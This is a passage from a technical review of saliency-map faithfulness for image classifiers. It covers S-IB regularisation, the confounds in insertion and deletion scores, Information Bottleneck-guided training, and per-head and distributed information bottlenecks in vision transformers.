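Shu and colleagues tested faithfulness with two common scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels, starting with the most salient, and records the probability of the target class after each step. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, again recording the probability. Each score is the area under the probability curve. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

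The table gives the change with S-IB in percentage points, averaged over the six explainers and R itself used as a map.

| Classifier | Birds: insertion | Deletion | Pets: insertion | Deletion | Dog breeds: insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +1.8 | +0.1 | +5.4 | +0.9 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | +10.8 | −1.2 | +4.9 | +2.3 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | +14.4 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +1.6 | +14.2 | +5.7 |
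| ViT-B/32 | +4.7 | +1.2 | +3.4 | −0.5 | +5.2 | +1.1 |

Average insertion improved in all 12 settings, but average deletion got worse in nine. The effect also varied by method. For ResNet-50 on birds, for example, deletion improved for all three CAM methods but worsened for all three gradient methods.

The first version concludes from the insertion gains that the maps better reflect what the model uses, and calls deletion relatively stable. The revised paper no longer claims that faithfulness improved in every case. It notes that deletion worsened for all seven kinds of map on pets with ResNet-50. Results were better on ordinary photographs, with insertion improving for all seven on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and deletion improving for four on CIFAR-100 and six on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, insertion rose by 84–96% for the gradient methods but only 12–13% for the CAM methods, which is another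 reason to doubt the first version's explanation of why CAM methods benefit more.

Insertion and deletion scores depend on the classifier as well as the map. Suppose an image has four tiles, and a classifier gives the right label with probability 1 if at least three are visible and probability 0 otherwise. Averaged over zero to four visible tiles, both scores are 0.4, whatever order the map puts the tiles in. If the classifier is retrained to need only two tiles, both scores rise to 0.6, which counts as better insertion and worse deletion even though no map has become better or worse.

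The scores moved in these directions in nine of the 12 settings. But the example can't fully explain the results, because insertion rose by more than deletion in every setting. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses the difference between the two scores as a combined measure, and by that measure S-IB improved the results in all 12. A more confident classifier could still account for some of the improvement, because if every probability along both curves rises by 20%, the gap between them also grows by 20%.

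One way to control for differences between classifiers is to include a random map as a baseline. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tested three classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and compared each map's curve with the curve for a random order of pixels on the same classifier. The S-IB tables have no such baseline. If S-IB raised insertion scores as much for random orders as for the explainers' maps, the gain would come from the classifier's tolerance of incomplete pictures.

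Insertion and deletion also moved together in a medical experiment. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to recognise three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices. They added a loss term from an earlier method that encourages the Grad-CAM map to move with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of cases, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third score, based on removing whole regions at a time, stayed at 0.57.

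For one kind of tumour, meningioma, both scores fell instead, insertion from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion from 0.69 to 0.41. Akter and colleagues used a single random seed and treat the differences as descriptive, but they argue that improvements in localisation and faithfulness need separate evidence. This applies to their data because earlier work had found that the tumour type in these slices is predictable from information outside the tumour, so a map centred on the tumour could miss evidence that the classifier uses.

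### Training towards a map from Information Bottleneck Attribution

An earlier method trains the classifier to match a particular map. *Improving Interpretability by Information Bottleneck Saliency Guided Localization* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) starts from a trained classifier and computes two maps for each image. One is the product of the last feature maps and their gradients, as in Grad-CAM but without averaging the gradients over positions. The other comes from Information Bottleneck Attribution.

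The method then looks for altered feature maps that bring the gradient map closer to the attribution map. Another term reduces the overlap between the map for the correct class and the map for the most probable wrong class, counting only the top 35% of the correct class's map. Finally, training updates the weights so that the classifier produces features like the altered ones while still predicting the right label. (The printed algorithm applies the overlap term only when the correct class and the wrong class are the same, which can't happen, so the condition is probably a misprint.)

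The target map shows a region that would be sufficient for the label, which may not be the region the classifier used. Matching the gradient map to it makes the two explainers agree, but if both highlight the background, the loss does not push them towards the object. S-IB does not require choosing a target map, but its foreground also comes from the classifier.

On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with marked objects, Zhou and colleagues compared their maps with Grad-CAM and six other explainers. With ResNet-50, 65.1% of their map's total fell inside the object's box, compared with 60.1% for Grad-CAM. Overlap was nearly the same (32.7% and 32.2%), and Grad-CAM scored higher on a third measure of agreement with boxes (60.3% against 58.9%). Zhou and colleagues' map differs from Grad-CAM in its formula and also uses a retrained classifier, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.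 Applying their formula to the original classifier would show how much the training contributed.

They also tested whether the highlighted part of a picture was enough for the classifier. With only that part visible, ResNet-50's confidence fell by an average of 33.8%, compared with 35.4% for the best other method. They say the training preserves accuracy but give no accuracy figures.

In a further test on three pictures, more and more pixels were deleted at random from the salient region. The probability of the correct class fell faster after the training than before it, which the paper interprets as a sign that the map had become more accurate. But the two sets of probabilities come from different classifiers, so the faster fall could also mean that the retrained classifier tolerates missing pixels less well.

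### Tidier maps or a better classifier

S-IB's background penalty favours predictions that are insensitive to small changes in the background, but a classifier can satisfy it and still depend on the background. Suppose a feature b is 1 for water and −1 for land, and the probability of "water bird" is 1/(1 + exp(−10b)). At b = 1 the slope is only about 0.0005, so a gradient map shows almost nothing in the water. Yet replacing the water with land changes the probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

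R shrinks as the probability of one class approaches 1, so the penalty can also fall because the classifier becomes more confident. Greater confidence on partly visible pictures would also raise the insertion score.

Score-CAM offers some evidence that S-IB changes more than gradients. It weights the feature maps without gradients, by running masked versions of the picture forward through the network. With ResNet-50, its overlap with the boxes rose by 0.4 points on birds, 1.3 on pets and 1.0 on dog breeds, so the network's features or its responses to masked pictures must also have changed. The higher accuracy is further evidence that the classifier changed. But neither result shows that the classifier relies less on backgrounds, since ordinary test pictures have the same kinds of background as the training pictures.

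The most useful control replaces the gradient-based mask with a random one during training. On CUB-200 with ResNet-50, the random mask still raised insertion by 3.2 points, about 30% of the full method's gain. This part of the gain cannot depend on finding the foreground, and probably comes from regularising gradients in general. The other 70% does depend on where the mask falls, which supports the idea of shaping the gradient region by region. However, we can't tell from insertion whether the trained classifier uses the bird more or only has better-arranged gradients.

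On the birds, the improvement in insertion from S-IB didn't depend on careful tuning. With other mask slopes, pooling windows and quantiles, insertion stayed between 58.3 and 58.9, compared with 59.2 at the default settings and 48.5 without S-IB. Other forms of HSIC gave between 58.6 and 59.1. The tests of the mask settings recorded only insertion.

Training took 2.4 times as long with S-IB, because updating the weights requires computing the gradient of a gradient. An ordinary classifier might also gain some accuracy from that much extra computation. S-IB adds no computation after training, but a classifier already in use needs retraining, as it does with a built-in mask.

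The first version of the paper gives two examples of better behaviour. In a picture of a bird over water, S-IB weakened the response to the bird's reflection. For a Siamese cat, the maps moved from the tail to the face, which the first version says shows a real change in what the network learned. The bird example is poor evidence because it uses guided backpropagation, which failed the original weight randomisation test. The revised paper says that its own guided backpropagation examples do not establish a causal effect. A direct test would replace the water, or cover the cat's tail, and compare how much the two classifiers' predictions change. Alshami and colleagues ran a similar test of AIM on birds moved to new backgrounds.

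A classifier can also be trained to improve the scores used to evaluate its explanations. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) fine-tunes a classifier directly to raise insertion scores and lower deletion scores. Good scores after such training show that the optimisation worked, but a separate test is needed to find out whether the maps are faithful. Judging the maps by eye is not enough, because Nielsen and colleagues found that training classifiers to withstand noise can make their maps more plausible without making them more faithful.

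## Limiting what image patches tell each other in a vision transformer

S-IB leaves every pixel available to the classifier and shapes only the classifier's gradients. Murphy's training-time method also leaves every pixel available, but it limits how much information one part of the image can pass to another.

### Patches, heads and the residual stream

Murphy uses ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. It cuts a 224 × 224 picture into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 192 numbers. The network has 12 blocks, and each block adds updates to the list instead of replacing it. This running total is the patch's residual stream.

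Three attention heads in each block produce one kind of update, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) produces the other. For every patch, a head computes a weight for each of the 196 patches, including the patch itself, and uses the weights to average information from their lists. The MLP is a small network that processes each patch's list separately, so information can move between patches only through attention.

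After the last block, the classifier averages the 196 lists, and a linear layer turns the average into class scores. Many vision transformers instead use an extra token to collect information from the patches. Without attention, that token would receive no information from the image. With averaging, the network can still classify images when no information passes between patches.

### A penalty on every message

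Murphy puts a separate bottleneck on each of the 36 heads. When a head has computed its update Δ for a patch, an encoder turns Δ into the means and standard deviations of a few Gaussians. The network draws a random sample z from them, and a decoder turns z back into an update. Only this noisy version enters the patch's residual stream. The loss is

cross-entropy + β × Σ KL(q(z|Δ) ‖ standard Gaussian),

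where q(z|Δ) is the encoder's distribution and the sum covers all heads and patches. Each KL term is the usual upper bound on the information that z carries about Δ. An update that is the same for every patch in every image adds nothing to the penalty, because the decoder can produce it from pure noise.

The penalty can overstate how much information passes between patches. It counts a head's update even when the head gives most of its weight to the receiving patch itself, so that almost nothing has moved. It also counts a message in full when the patch already holds the same information or another head has already delivered it. Murphy's description of the bottlenecks as restricting the variety of updates is more accurate.

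The values of β are hard to compare with those of other methods. If the code sums the penalties as the formula does, one nat at a single patch adds 10 to the loss at β = 10, more than the cross-entropy of 4.6 from guessing among 100 classes. One head still carried messages at that setting, so the code may average over patches instead.

### From 69% to 78% accuracy

Murphy trained a separate model for each value of β on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The unmodified ViT-Tiny classified 78.2% of the validation images correctly. A version without attention blocks, which processes each patch separately until the final average, reached 69.2%. Both figures are means over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

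The model can thus reach most of the accuracy without communication between patches. The loss of communication may not explain the whole 9-point gap, because removing the attention blocks also removes weights that could have refined a patch using its own content.

About 20 nats (28 bits) of messages per image, or one nat for every ten patches, raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points. That is roughly four times the information needed to identify one of 100 classes. Increasing this tenfold, to one nat per patch, added about 2 more points. Over much of the range, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the information, so each further gain of that size would need about ten times as many nats. With no penalty on messages (β = 0), the bottlenecked model came within about a point of the unmodified one. Murphy attributes the remaining gap to the bottlenecks themselves, since every update still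 has to pass through an encoder and a decoder.

The messages let the network interpret one patch in the light of another. They don't give the classifier new pixels, because every patch already contributes to the final average. Suppose Puli and colleagues' images of cats and dogs had a single colour patch, where blue meant the label was the upper animal and red meant it was the lower one. If each patch added its own score separately, no set of scores could classify every image correctly, because changing blue to red would have to favour "dog" in some images and "cat" in others.

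A single 1-bit message solves the problem by sending the colour, red or blue, to the upper animal's patch. That patch can then add a double-strength score for its animal when the colour is blue and nothing when it is red. The lower animal's patch always adds a normal score for its own animal.

### From disagreement to consensus

Because the last layer is linear, scoring the average of the patches gives the same result as scoring each patch and averaging the scores. Murphy treats the scores of each patch as its vote and measures how much the votes disagree. He takes the top class for each patch and computes

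1 / Σ p²,

where p is the share of patches that favour a given class and the sum covers all classes. The result is an effective number of classes. It is 1 if all patches agree, 2 if they split evenly between two classes, and 1.22 if they split 90 to 10.

Without attention, the effective number often exceeded 50, and the range of patch scores was about 100 or more. Both were smaller in the unmodified model, and lowering β moved the networks smoothly from one extreme to the other. The version without attention was still right 69.2% of the time, so the wrong votes must often have been spread over too many answers for any one of them to win.

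Those disorderly votes form an unusually clean saliency map. Each one depends only on the patch's own 16 × 16 pixels and its position, and together they make up the score that the classifier used. When patches exchange more information, their votes agree better but are harder to interpret, because a patch of grass can vote for "dog" based on information it received from the patches showing the dog.

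### What the first active heads carry

A high β leaves most heads inactive, which makes the others easier to study. Murphy counts a head as active if its penalty exceeds 0.01 nats for at least one patch in the validation set. One head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1, and all 36 at β = 0.01.

At β = 10, the only active head was in the last block, so every patch had gone through eleven blocks without any information from the others, and no later head could pass on its message. Most patches received the same uninformative update, and the penalty was below 0.5 nats for 99% of patches. The message was effectively one number, and strongly negative values seemed to mark patches that resembled others in the image, as in a repeated texture.

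To test this, Murphy chose a random patch in each of 1,024 images and pasted copies of it over 4, 16 or 64 other places. The number fell further with more copies. One head at β = 4 also responded systematically to the copies, but another did not. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a general reaction to damaged images, even though 64 copies cover a third of the image.

A head that seemed to respond to repetition appeared in all three training runs at β = 10, and the messages from these heads agreed closely. This consistency is much better evidence than a few striking examples. However, the copying test only shows what changes the message and doesn't measure how the message affects the prediction.

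The heads became harder to interpret as β fell. Few of the 14 active heads at β = 1 closely matched any of the four at β = 4. Murphy acknowledges that a wide gap remains between models simple enough to study this way and those that approach an ordinary transformer's accuracy. *Transformers as Communication Systems* uses the same bottlenecks and also applies them to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels.

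### A map of where messages arrive

Summing the penalties of all heads at each patch gives a 14 × 14 map in nats. The map is bright at patches that receive information through attention, not at the patches that supply it, so its meaning differs from that of the similar-looking maps from Information Bottleneck Attribution. It also does not measure a patch's own evidence, which reaches the final average through the patch's residual stream without any penalty.

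The version without attention is the extreme case. Its map would be blank for every image, although it classifies 69.2% of them correctly.

In the example with the cats and dogs, the map would highlight the upper animal in every picture, even when the lower one determines the label. The colour patch would stay blank, although it supplied the message. Another network could solve the task with a 1-bit message in the other direction, by moving the identity of the relevant animal to the colour patch and making the prediction there. Its map would highlight only the colour patch. The map therefore depends on how a particular network has learned to route information, as well as on where the evidence is.

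A head's attention weights give some indication of where a message came from. In the copying test, they highlighted the pasted patches. But the weights do not measure information in nats, and a patch with a large weight may supply content that the encoder then discards.

Murphy drew his main example maps at random from the 10% of images on which the models with and without attention disagreed most. These images suit the method because communication made a large difference to their predictions. For most images, the predictions were similar across the whole range of models, so a map of messages would explain little about the predicted label.

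### A separate bottleneck for each input

To measure the evidence itself, the bottlenecks would have to sit at the input. The distributed information bottleneck, which Estella Aguerri and Zaidi proposed in 2018, compresses several sources of information separately before combining them. Murphy and Dani Bassett later used it to find out which parts of an input matter for predicting an output. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, apply it to tables of data. Each feature in the table passes through its own noisy encoder, and an unrestricted network then combines the results. The objective is

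minimise β Σ I(Uᵢ;Xᵢ) − I(U;Y),

where Xᵢ is one feature, Uᵢ is its noisy version, and U is all the noisy versions together.

The bottlenecks have to come before the features combine, because with a single bottleneck afterwards, the network can work out the answer first and compress that. *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (Murphy and Bassett, 2022) shows the difference by predicting the colour at each position in the Mona Lisa. A single bottleneck only degraded the colours. With separate bottlenecks for horizontal and vertical position, the picture turned into coarser and coarser blocks as β rose. The vertical information lasted longer, which showed that it explained more of the colour.

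In one test on tabular data, a network used 12 features describing the date, time and weather to predict how many bikes people would hire. A few bits, mostly from the hour, gave most of the full model's accuracy. With about 2 bits in total, the encoders mainly separated commuting times, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. With 4 bits, the network did about as well as a model that had all the features but could only add up their separate effects. A single training run covered the whole range because β rose gradually during training, whereas the attention bottlenecks need a new model for each value.

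The encoders show which differences between inputs reach the network, but not how the network uses them. For example, they can show that the model distinguishes 8 am from 3 am without showing how that changes the forecast. Murphy and Bassett warn that this makes the results easy to over-interpret.

For an image, the natural features to compress would be the patches. The closest experiment is in physics. *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (Murphy and Bassett, 2023) predicted where a simulated glass would suddenly rearrange under strain. An encoder compressed each particle's position separately, and a transformer then combined the results. With 66 bits in total, the penalty per particle was highest in sparsely filled rings near the centre of the region. The encoders were not designed to detect rings, so the pattern came from the data.

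A version for images would add noise to each patch before the first block and apply the penalty there. The map would show how much information each patch supplies, including evidence that the attention bottlenecks pass on without a penalty. If the penalty for a patch were exactly zero, the rest of the network would receive only noise from it, so its pixels could not affect the prediction. Each encoder would receive only its own patch, so it could not take in information from other patches through its receptive field, or use a blank patch to signal a label that it had worked out from the rest of the image.

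The encoders' limited input would also make the map less specific. In the cats and dogs example, an encoder for one animal has no access to the colour, so it cannot leave out the animal when the colour makes that animal irrelevant. At a small β, all three patches would pass 1 bit each, and the map would highlight both animals in every picture. A patch of water at a given position would likewise get the same score whether or not the picture contained a bird. The score would reflect how useful such a patch is across the training images, not how much this particular prediction depended on it.
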